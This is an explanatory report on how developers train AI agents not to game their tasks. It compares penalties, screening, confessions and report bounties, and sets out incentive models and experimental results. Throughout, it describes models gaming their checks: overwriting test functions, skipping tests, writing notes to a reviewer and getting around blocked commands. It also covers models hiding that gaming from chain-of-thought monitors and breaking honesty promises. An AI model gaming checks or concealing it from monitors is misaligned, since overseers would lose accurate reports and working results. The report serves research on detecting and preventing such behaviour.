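# Rewarding admission versus punishing detection when training AI agents not to game tasks

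## Two ways to train an agent not to game its task

Reward hacking, or gaming, happens when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring, without doing what the task's designer intended. It is a common by-product of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method developers use to turn language models into agents that write software or operate a computer over many steps. Developers can train against gaming in two broad ways. They can look for it and take reward away from attempts where they find it, but this can teach the agent to hide what it does. Or they can reward the agent for saying that it took a shortcut, that it failed, or that the task itself is flawed, but this can teach it to report faults that do not exist.

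### How reinforcement learning comes to reward a shortcut

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The robot's owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. If the reward depends on visible clutter instead, the robot can earn a high reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

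The trainer gives a language model a task, such as a programming problem, and has it produce several complete attempts. A grader, which may be a set of automated tests or another model, scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in much of the work on gaming, compares each attempt's score, or reward, with the average for the group of attempts at the same task. The reward minus this average is the attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. Many versions also divide this difference by the spread of rewards within the group.

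In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with 16 attempts at each. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3.0. Suppose all 16 attempts compile and four of them pass. The average reward is 1.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +2.25 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.75, before any division by the spread. If all 16 scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

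This arithmetic is the same however an attempt earned its score. In the same experiment, the problem description names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. Wong and colleagues saw the model write versions that return immediately without checking anything, print the test values instead of comparing them with the right answers, or try only the elementary examples from the problem statement. Such an attempt can receive the full 3.5. On a hard problem that none of the other 15 attempts solves, the group's average is about 0.69 and the gamed attempt's advantage is about +2.8, more than an honest solution earned in the example above. GRPO therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on problems where honest success is rare.

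What counts as gaming is partly a matter of definition. Wong and colleagues count an attempt as gaming if it passes tests the model wrote for itself but fails the real ones. They put correct solutions that also overwrite the tests in a separate class. In November 2025, the US standards agency NIST judged gaming in evaluations mainly by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the prompt forbade the shortcut or the model could have known better. Gaming can also occur outside coding tasks. Wong and colleagues built a medical chat task in which agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis earns half marks, and a biography task in which the model can raise its score by adding detail at the expense of truth.

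### Why graders have flaws

Graders measure stand-ins that leave out part of what people want, and agents learn in training to exploit the omission. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives examples of such stand-ins: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the problem in software tests, which may overlook required behaviour, reject valid solutions or give different results on different runs. An agent that can run code and go online has even more ways to game its task. One of Xiaomi's agents, asked to repair an old version of the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and inspected its source code, which already contained the fix.

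Xiaomi's response shows how much work it takes to build a sound grader. Its engineers deleted leftover build files, removed later entries from the version history and cut off network access. They then ran a dedicated "hack agent" to look for exploits in the training environments (the tasks and their files, tools and graders). The agent found many exploits that the engineers had never seen in training, and it kept finding more after each round of repairs until none turned up. Gaming still occurred during training. The share of attempts with confirmed gaming stayed below 2%, but Xiaomi was generating about 25,000 attempts per training step, so even 1% would be 250 attempts per step. That share also excludes any gaming the audit missed.

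Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers and caveats to game a reward that Anthropic had introduced to encourage honesty. In April the company froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that ranged from gaming to broken tasks. Some tasks were impossible to solve without cheating. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could vet them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real flaws as false alarms.

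In a similar case that Rogero notes, the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and their agents tried other commands to get around the block. After models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both identified their training environments as one source of the problem, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment of its own incidents that reducing gaming in training becomes harder as models advance. If graders can't be made perfect, developers have to decide how training should treat the gaming that gets past them.

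### Penalties, payments and permission

Most approaches use a monitor to flag suspected gaming. The monitor is either a second model or a classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Some monitors read the code or text that the trained model submits, while others read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. The table lists six ways to use a monitor or do without one.

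| Regime | What earns reward | What loses reward | What the trainer must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A high task score without a flag | An attempt that the monitor flags | Whether an attempt gamed the task |
| Screening | A high task score without a flag | Nothing: flagged attempts drop out of training | Whether an attempt gamed the task |
| Confession, task reward kept | A high task score, gamed or not; separately, an honest report afterwards | A dishonest report | Whether the report matches what the agent did |
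| Exit option | A high task score or, in some versions, a justified stop | Stopping when the task was feasible | Whether anyone could do the task properly |
| Report bounty | A correct report that the task is open to gaming, in place of the task score | A false report | Whether the reported flaw exists |
| Inoculation prompting | A high task score, gamed or not, under a prompt that allows gaming | Nothing | How the model behaves later, without the permission |

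Penalties and screening need the same monitor but differ in how a flagged attempt affects training. In the programming example, a penalty of 3.0 for overwriting the tests lowers a flagged attempt's score from 3.5 to 0.5, the score of code that compiles but fails. If other attempts solved the problem, 0.5 is below average and training discourages the gaming. If none did, all 16 attempts score the same, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. A larger penalty would discourage gaming in both cases. Screening removes the flagged attempt, so training neither strengthens nor weakens what the model did. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a mild penalty. On most coding tasks, the grader resets the reward of a confirmed case to zero and recomputes the group's average, so the gamed attempt counts as an ordinary failure.

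If the monitor flags an honest solution by mistake, a penalty trains the model away from honest work, while screening wastes one attempt. If it misses a gamed solution, the shortcut gets full reward under both methods. Any kind of gaming that the monitor tends to miss will therefore become more common. If the model starts hiding the signs that the monitor looks for while it continues to game the task, this is called obfuscation.

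A confession is a separate report that the model writes after a task and that is scored only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, by four OpenAI researchers (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), makes the case for this method. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the paper compares it to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep what it gained by misbehaving. The model keeps its task reward because losing it for confessing would give it a reason to stay silent. However, the scheme does not reduce the reward for gaming. Someone also has to judge whether the report is true, although the judge has something specific to check if the report names the shortcut.

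An exit option lets the agent stop and say that it cannot do the task properly. It suits tasks with no honest solution, where the agent could otherwise only fail or cheat. A trainer who rewards stopping has to distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, or the agent will learn to give up early.

A report bounty rewards an agent for showing that it could game the task, rather than for confessing what it did. The reward is larger than the one for passing the task. An agent that has found a working exploit can usually demonstrate it, so its claim should be easier to check than a claim about what it did or meant. Without a check, the agent could also collect the bounty on sound tasks by falsely claiming that it could game them.

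Inoculation prompting is a third approach, in which the trainer tells the model during training that gaming is allowed and lets it keep the reward. In Rogero's explanation, the model then trains only on cases in which it follows instructions, though some of those instructions may be dubious. The hope is that gaming with permission will not teach the model to misbehave in other situations.

### Less gaming, visible gaming and lasting honesty

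Developers want at least three things from these regimes, and success at one can hide failure at another. The most obvious is less gaming, meaning that the agent exploits a flaw in a smaller share of its attempts. Developers cannot measure this by counting flags, because the number of flags falls both when an agent stops gaming and when it gets better at hiding it. They need some independent knowledge of what happened, such as results from a set of real tests that the agent could not overwrite.

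Another aim is to bring the remaining gaming to light, through a monitor or the agent's own admission. For example, an agent that games 20% of its tasks and is open about 90% of those cases would have hidden gaming in 2% of its tasks. An agent that games only 5% of its tasks but conceals 80% of those cases would have hidden gaming in 4%. The second agent cheats far less but leaves its developer with twice as much undiscovered cheating. Visibility is useful because a developer can fix a flaw it knows about. Anthropic could roll back its February run because its staff could read the notes to the reviewer. False admissions reduce that value because they take time to check and make the true ones easier to dismiss.

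The last aim is honesty that lasts outside training. A user who asks an agent to fix a program has no hidden set of correct answers and doesn't reward the agent for admitting faults. The agent may have learned to admit faults only in the format, and on the kinds of task, that earned a reward in training. Habits from training do carry over to other tasks, though not always the ones a developer would choose. Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to the reviewer, for example, had spread from tasks whose prompts included a reviewer to tasks whose prompts did not. To test for lasting honesty, a researcher has to give the trained model unfamiliar tasks and leave out the cue that training linked to the reward.

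### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory comes first because it takes few resources and gives exact results. For an agent that responds to payoffs, a formal model of incentives can show when admitting a fault brings a higher payoff than hiding it. It can also show that a scheme would fail even for such an agent. A neural network under training may not behave like that agent. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a quantity in the rule that updates the network, so a network that has never tried confessing cannot respond to the reward or penalty for doing so.

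Controlled training experiments get closer. Researchers train copies of the same model with and without an intervention, in an environment with a known loophole, so they can tell whether the model used it in each attempt. The results still depend heavily on chance. In *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post on an earlier version of their coding environment, Wong, Engels and Nanda called it critical to run multiple seeds, which means repeating the training with different random starting conditions. In their later paper, they use ten runs per setting. They also acknowledge that known loopholes with clear labels are simpler than most of what developers face, and that a larger model than Qwen3-4B might behave in more sophisticated ways.

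Tests of released models cover the systems that people use. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one such test, ImpossibleBench, as copies of standard programming tasks whose tests contradict the task, so that a model can pass only by gaming or by writing code for the special case. Every pass is therefore a sign of gaming. Outsiders seldom know how a developer rewarded its model, so they cannot tell from such a test which part of the training produced the behaviour.

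Developers' own reports describe training at a scale that no academic group can match, but they rarely include a comparison run, and the developer decides what to disclose. Anthropic made one such comparison to test its suspicion that quality control had prevented worse incidents. It trained a model on 80 environments known to be open to gaming, then tested that model, the version from before this training and several of its public models on the same simulated incidents. Such an experiment can only approximate a full production run without the quality control. Several of the regimes in the table are partly or wholly proposals, and those can be judged only by the quality of the arguments for them.

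People used both regimes on one another long before applying them to AI. Competition authorities offer leniency, a reduced sanction, to firms that report their own cartels, and aviation and medicine protect staff who report errors. The records from these schemes cover years of real, high-stakes behaviour, which no training experiment does. They also share AI's measurement problem, since an authority can count only the offences that come to light. The comparison is limited because a company director can read the leniency rules and take legal advice before deciding whether to confess, while training adjusts a model's behaviour after it has acted, thousands of attempts at a time.

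## What models of incentives predict

A model of incentives assigns a payoff to each action and predicts that the agent will choose the action with the highest payoff. Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming problem on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a gamed attempt has a 50% chance. If the payoff is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average payoff is 0.1 for honest work and 0.5 for gaming. Adding penalties and rewards to these payoffs shows when honest work, or at least an honest report, becomes the better choice.

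### What a penalty has to catch

Suppose a monitor checks each attempt, and any attempt it catches gaming scores −1, whatever the tests showed. If the monitor catches gaming with probability d, gaming scores 0.5(1 − d) − d on average, or 0.5 − 1.5d. If the monitor catches open gaming 90% of the time, open gaming averages −0.85, far below the 0.1 for honest work. But the agent may also be able to game less visibly, for example by leaving its plan out of its chain of thought. If the monitor catches this hidden gaming only 20% of the time, hidden gaming averages 0.2, twice as much as honest work. Hidden gaming scores less than honest work only when 0.5 − 1.5d is below 0.1, so the penalty deters gaming only if the monitor catches more than about 27% of hidden gaming, however much open gaming it catches.

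Economists have long explained crime in the same way. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. If the offence brings an income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts income into utility. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different costs and benefits. The programming example fits the formula if utility is the average score. Y is 0.5, p is d, and f is 1.5, because a caught agent loses the 0.5 it could expect from the tests and a further 1.

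A harsher punishment can make up for weaker detection if the offender cares only about the average outcome. If the penalty score is −3 instead of −1, the monitor needs to catch only about 11% of hidden gaming. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment, although he found no prominent theory that explained why.

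In training, harsher penalties increase what an agent gains by hiding its gaming. Cutting the detection rate from 90% to 20% gains the agent 1.05 under a penalty score of −1 and 2.45 under −3. Harsher penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, honest work earns about 0.05 under the milder penalty and about −0.06 under the harsher one. In the second case, an agent would do better to submit nothing and score 0.

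A harsher penalty can also weaken detection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends Becker's reasoning to two models, a solver that does the task and an auditor that decides whether to check the solver's work. The auditor earns reward for catching misconduct but loses some for each audit and each false alarm. If the solver always behaves, the auditor gains nothing by checking, so training teaches it to stop. The solver can then misbehave undetected, which makes auditing worthwhile again.

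In the only equilibrium, the solver sometimes misbehaves and the auditor sometimes checks. The auditor checks just often enough that the solver expects the same payoff from misconduct as from good conduct. In the programming example, that rate is 0.4 (the extra gain from gaming) divided by 1.5 (the loss when caught), or about 27%. A penalty score of −3 lowers the rate of checking to 11% but leaves the amount of misconduct unchanged, because that depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If the auditor gains 1 from a catch and loses 0.1 for an audit and 0.5 for a false alarm, the solver behaves (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5), or 60%, of the time under either penalty.

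Agarwal and colleagues show that this balance is generally unstable, so they adjust the rewards as the two models learn. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, they reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52%. Their experiment concerns wrong answers given when the model should have abstained, not gaming. The theoretical result also requires an auditor that can become less vigilant. A monitor that reads every attempt and applies a fixed standard won't, but a developer who sees few flags might well spend less on monitoring.

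### Paying for a report

Suppose the trainer drops the penalty and asks for a report after every task. The agent earns another 1 if a judge accepts the report as honest. If the judge accepts 90% of honest reports, an agent that games the task and confesses earns an average of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while an agent that works honestly and reports honestly earns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. Gaming still earns 0.4 more, the same advantage it had without the report.

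A separate reward for confessing therefore helps the developer learn about a larger share of the gaming, but does not itself reduce how often the agent games the task. Gaming may still fall if the developer uses the reports to repair the task.

The reward favours confessing over lying if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false denials. If the judge accepts half of all false denials, an agent that games the task earns 1.0 by denying it and 1.4 by confessing. Barak and colleagues expect the judge to meet this condition because they think honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. If the judge accepts 90% of false denials, the advantage of confessing disappears.

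The same payment can even make gaming more attractive. A named shortcut is easier to check than a claim that nothing went wrong, so the judge might accept 95% of confessions to gaming but only 80% of true reports of honest work. Gaming would then earn 1.45 and honest work 0.9, increasing gaming's advantage from 0.4 to 0.55. A trainer can avoid this by using the report's reward to adjust only how the model writes reports, and the task's reward to adjust only how it does the task.

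Punishing the gaming that confessions reveal can make denial more rewarding than confession. Suppose that an admission of gaming now replaces the task score with −1, and that a denial the judge rejects does the same and also forfeits the reward for the report. Confessing then earns −1 + 0.9, or −0.1, while denial earns 0.25 if the judge accepts it half the time and 1.25 if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. An honest agent's average also falls, to 0.89, because the judge wrongly rejects 10% of its true reports.

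| What the agent does | Average payoff if a confession leaves the task score alone | Average payoff if a confession triggers the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and says so | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Games and confesses | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Games and denies it, believed 50% of the time | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Games and denies it, believed 90% of the time | 1.4 | 1.25 |

With the penalty in place, the outcome depends on how often the judge believes false denials. If it believes fewer than 36% of them, honest work earns the most reward, and an agent that has gamed the task earns more by confessing than by lying. Between 36% and about 76%, honest work still earns the most, but an agent that has gamed the task earns more by lying, so a lack of confessions would not show that gaming was rare. Above that, gaming the task and denying it earns the most.

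### What an offender should pay for reporting

Legal economists have worked out how to encourage offenders to report themselves without giving up deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines a share p of the population and imposes a fine s on anyone it finds has committed a harmful act. A person who reports the act first pays a smaller sum r and is not examined. Staying silent costs an offender ps on average, so offenders report if r is no more than ps. Kaplow and Shavell set r equal to ps. If the fine is 100 and the chance of examination is 20%, a person who reports pays 20.

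Deterrence stays the same because an offence costs 20 on average whether or not the offender reports it, so people still offend only if they gain more than 20. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine people who have come forward. If it examines 20% of a population of 1,000 with 300 offenders, it carries out 200 examinations without self-reporting. With self-reporting, it examines 20% of the 700 people who report nothing, or 140. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit from paying 20 for certain instead of facing a 20% chance of paying 100.

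In the programming problem, this design would replace a confessing agent's task score with the average score for silent gaming. If the monitor catches 40% of hidden gaming, that average is −0.1. Honest work, which scores 0.1, is still the better choice, and an agent that has gamed loses nothing by confessing. If the monitor catches only 20%, the average rises to 0.2, and the agent does best to game and confess. This kind of leniency preserves the deterrence that detection already provides but can't add to it.

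Barak and colleagues' confession scheme differs from this design because the agent keeps its gain and faces no penalty, so r is in effect zero. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people offend if their gain is at least the smaller of r and ps. With r at zero, anyone with something to gain would offend and then report it. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions reveal misconduct instead of preventing it.

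Rewarding reports also removes a safeguard against false admission. In the legal model, nobody confesses to an act they did not commit, because confessing costs money. Once a confession earns a reward, only the judge's scrutiny stops an agent from inventing faults, and experiments have to establish how large the reward can be before agents start doing so. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that rewards for telling the truth and for doing no harm might improve on their scheme. Giving honest and gaming agents the same reward leaves out the reward for doing no harm.

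Several of their extensions bear on how a trainer might use reports:

- **Partial confessions.** When there are several offences of different gravity, the authority should examine people who report nothing most often and people who admit lesser offences somewhat less often. If the worst offence costs a reporter 20 and a minor one costs 10, with a maximum fine of 100, the examination rates are 20% for people who report nothing and about 11% for those who admit the minor offence. Without those checks, an agent could admit a trivial shortcut to avoid scrutiny of a serious one.
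- **Mistaken examinations.** If examinations miss 10% of offences, the price of reporting in the earlier example falls from 20 to 18. Since every guilty person reports at that price, the only people whom examinations go on to convict are innocent. A penalty in training that worked this well would fall entirely on honest work that the monitor had misread.
- **The cost of handling reports.** With a 20% examination rate, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as processing a report and collecting the payment. Nor may there be any saving when one officer at the roadside can watch all the traffic. A cheap monitor that reads every attempt is in much the same position as that officer, so the main saving would come from fewer expensive audits by people or stronger models.

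Kaplow and Shavell also suggest why many real offenders don't confess. The discount may be too small, offenders may misjudge the risk or not realise they have broken a rule, and some know that the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular. The last reason is a particular problem for a trainer, who has to set the settlement without knowing how much hidden gaming the monitor misses. If the trainer set it at −0.85, based on the 90% detection rate for open gaming, an agent that could earn 0.2 by hiding its gaming would not confess. Authorities that run leniency programmes for companies face the same uncertainty.

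### Whether trained models respond to payoffs

These models assume that the agent compares payoffs and picks the largest. Alex Turner disputed this view of reinforcement learning in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward acts on a model by updating its network, so a model can earn a lot of reward without representing it or having it as a goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His claim covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

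The objection rules out reading the payoff table as a description of a model's motives, but some of the table's predictions don't depend on motives. Agarwal and colleagues say that training gives an agent an incentive only when it makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about reward. Training can therefore make hiding more common even if the model has no plan to deceive. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem use the same shortcut, the monitor catches 15 of them, and the one it misses passes the tests. The average score is −0.875, so the missed attempt has an advantage of +1.875 before any division by the spread of the scores. Training makes everything about that attempt more likely, including whatever caused the monitor to miss it, which may be only the absence of a comment in the code.

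As with confessing, training can't strengthen a way of hiding that the model never tries. If the model hides its gaming in one attempt in 1,000, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing an example. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue that many current models probably finish training without learning some profitable ways of gaming because they never came across them. A penalty may therefore leave an agent honest even where the payoff table favours hiding, if honest solutions turn up often and well-hidden gaming almost never does. This becomes less likely as training runs get longer and models try more things.

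Sampling causes less trouble for confessions, since the trainer can ask for a report after every attempt. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme is more affected, because its full fine works mainly as a threat. In their basic model, every offender reports, so none pays the full fine. A penalty that never occurs in training does not change a network's weights, so a trainer who wanted to deter denial would have to keep catching and punishing some denials.

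The more reliable predictions are about the direction in which training pushes behaviour. Penalising detected gaming favours any less detectable version that an agent tries, and penalising admissions favours denial once some denials succeed. A separate reward for reports does not reduce the advantage of gaming if honest and gaming agents are equally likely to collect it. The exact thresholds, such as 27% and 36%, are less reliable because training may stop well before behaviour reaches the option that has the highest reward.

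Payoffs are also weak evidence of what a model will do after training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe several motives that would earn the same reward, including a desire for reward itself, a long-term goal that the model serves by scoring well for now, and a set of narrower habits. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

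There is evidence that some models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

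A version of the model from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In separate coding-style tests, training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to game its tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

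These results weaken the strongest form of the objection, that a model's beliefs about reward make little difference to its behaviour. They do not show that the models value reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues' measure also picks up a model that pleases graders to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues also treat the tendency as varying with the situation. But where a model does behave this way, the payoff table becomes a more literal guide to its choices, with the model's beliefs about detection and reward replacing the true rates. Such a model could confess reliably during training because it expects a judge to reward the truth, and stop when it no longer expects that.

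## Experiments that penalise gaming seen in a model's reasoning

If the payoff model is right, a penalty on detected gaming will favour any gaming that the monitor misses. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to demonstrate this in a language model's chain of thought, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They measured how much reading the agent's reasoning helps a monitor, then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward to see what the agent would learn.

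### Reading the reasoning without penalising it

The first measurements come from training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. For each task, the model received a codebase and had to add a feature so that all the unit tests (short automated checks of the code) passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older model that was much weaker at programming, prompted to look for attempts to get past the tests without writing working code. One version of the monitor saw only the model's actions and final output, while the other also saw the model's chain of thought.

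During training, the model found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip the tests. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew how many cases each monitor had missed.

| | Monitor reading actions only | Monitor reading actions and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
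| Share of early exits flagged | 40% | 93% |
| Share of skipped tests flagged | 80% | 97% |
| Share of both shortcuts flagged | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags that pointed to one of the two | 81% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. The last row understates the accuracy of both monitors, because it counts a flag on any other kind of gaming as an error. The model often stated its plan openly, and one chain of thought contained the words "Let's hack". The monitor found the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff did. Staff fixed the environments after they noticed each shortcut, and the gaming rate then dropped sharply. These were easy cases, though, and Baker and colleagues had no comparable count for gaming specific to one problem. In programming tasks, they found few examples that the monitor had missed.

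### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

For the second part, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. They told it not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. They counted an attempt as gamed if its code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This let them identify gaming without relying on the monitor, but it missed other shortcuts, such as writing the expected answers straight into the code.

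One agent earned reward whenever it passed the tests. Its gaming rose steadily, and it wrote openly about it in its chain of thought. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only this reasoning caught almost every case. A second agent earned reward only if it passed the tests without triggering that monitor. It wrote more honest solutions and gamed less than the first agent. But it still gamed at what Baker and colleagues call a fairly high rate, and the share the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

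The penalty therefore reduced gaming. Late in training, however, almost all the first agent's gaming was visible, while almost all the second agent's was hidden, so the second agent would have looked honest to anyone who checked only its flags.

Baker and colleagues distinguish light from heavy optimisation by how long an agent has trained against the same penalty. They compared a penalised agent with one that had never trained against the monitor. To make the comparison fair, they also used the monitor as a filter, having each agent produce solutions to a problem until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalised agent solved more problems honestly than the other agent and gamed no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of problems on which its accepted solution was gamed began to rise quickly, while the other agent's share stayed low.

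By the middle of training, the unpenalised agent gamed so often that it frequently produced no acceptable answer in 32 tries. A developer who uses the filter therefore gets fewer answers, but a missing answer at least shows that something is wrong. The penalised agent, by contrast, could always produce an answer that the monitor would accept.

In principle, a developer could stop training just before obfuscation sets in and keep the early gains. Baker and colleagues could identify that point because they could undo the edits to the tests, but few training environments allow such a check. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), recommends that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and use extreme caution even with light pressure.

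### Repeating the experiment on open models

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun an experiment on the company's own models and infrastructure. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reproduced obfuscation on open models, which anyone can download. The model could earn its reward honestly in one environment, built on a standard set of basic Python problems called MBPP, but only by gaming in the other, Largest Island.

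Comparing Largest Island with MBPP helps show whether obfuscation arises only when there is no honest way to earn the reward. In Largest Island, an agent that stops gaming earns nothing for the task, so hidden gaming is the only way to satisfy both the grader and the monitor. In MBPP, honest work would satisfy both, yet obfuscation still appeared, so the existence of an honest solution is not enough to prevent it. Although the monitor failed, classifiers reading the model's internal activity continued to detect most of the gaming.

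Chance can affect how often a penalty produces hidden gaming. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MBPP problems. The model could see one test for each problem, and hidden tests checked whether its code worked. The usual shortcut was to write the visible test's expected answer into the code.

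To apply Zhou and Tao's penalty, the trainer cuts the chain of thought short, has the model answer from what remains, and checks whether the result matches the model's final answer. The penalty therefore does not depend on suspicious wording. A model that copies an expected value can settle on its answer almost at once, whereas a real solution usually takes some working out. Before training, this method distinguished gamed from honest attempts moderately well, giving the gamed attempt the higher score in about three-quarters of pairs. Zhou and Tao tried two versions, one with a single cut and one with five, and ran each with three random seeds.

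Three of the six runs ended with gaming in 9% to 16% of attempts and honest solutions in 30% to 42%. The other three ended with gaming in 88% to 94%, close to the 98% in a run with no monitor. The median suspicion score was zero in all six, so a developer could not have used it to tell the runs apart, although the hidden tests showed the difference immediately.

In the three better runs, a penalty on reasoning coincided with much less gaming, but this is weak evidence that the penalty prevents gaming. Zhou and Tao had only one unmonitored run for comparison, and they do not describe the runs as controlled. Training lasted 120 steps, and in one of the worse runs gaming did not take over until step 96, so it might also have taken over in the better runs if training had continued. Zhou and Tao also used settings that tied the trained model only loosely to its original behaviour, and earlier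 work had linked such settings to more gaming and more evasion of monitors.

### Concealment beyond the penalised tasks and text

Zhou and Tao cite an experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which models penalised for revealing their gaming on some tasks also hid it on others. The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The models earned reward for following the leak, against their instructions, and lost reward if their reasoning revealed that they had done so. In each run, the researchers left one of four kinds of question out of training.

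On the kind they had left out, the models still followed the leak, and the monitor almost never flagged it. The same happened on medical questions where agreeing with the user's false belief could cause serious harm. Neither model had practised concealment on these questions. However, when the researchers rewrote the questions without the format used in training, the larger model's concealment carried over for only two of the four kinds. The clearest graphs also come from selected runs. These experiments show that obfuscation can spread, but not how often it would in a developer's training.

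Penalties can also affect reasoning that they do not directly target. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026), Drori and colleagues penalised only what the model submitted, but its chain of thought still became less revealing. They proposed two explanations. First, the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns for one can carry over to the other. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if innocuous reasoning tends to lead to answers that escape the penalty, training will reinforce that reasoning too.

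Baker and colleagues had raised the first possibility in 2025. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment learned from penalties on the final text could also spread to new tasks. Drori and colleagues suggested limiting the output penalty's effect on the reasoning by using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, or by applying the penalty only to the part of the update that concerns the output. Either method would give a developer some room to penalise visible faults without training the model to omit them from its reasoning.

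Reasoning can be uninformative even when training uses no monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters on deliberately faulty rewards. The first rewarded answers that exceeded the prompt's word limit. The second rewarded a model for preferring a response by Google's Gemini to another that people had rated equally. The third rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. They also trained control models with rewards that matched the instructions.

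The faulty rewards raised the average rate of gaming to 87%, against 5% for the controls. A monitor, a separate language model that read only the tasks and the chains of thought, flagged 18% of the gamed attempts. The reasoning mostly discussed the task in the prompt, which did not mention what the reward favoured. Yan and Hewitt made the reasoning more informative by having a language model study attempts and their rewards, infer what the reward favoured, and add a description of it to the prompt during training. Their two measures of how well the monitor worked rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points.

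These results show that a monitor can flag nothing even when no penalty has taught the model to hide its gaming. They do not give another explanation for what Baker and colleagues saw. In that experiment, the agent trained without the penalty had the same loophole and stayed almost fully open about using it, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

### Which rewards make reasoning less readable

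Some training that rewards or penalises the chain of thought leaves it readable. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to predict, before training starts, whether this will happen. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward favours whatever computation produces a high-scoring answer, while the reasoning reward favours certain words. The prediction depends on whether text that earns the reasoning reward can still describe the computation that earns the output reward.

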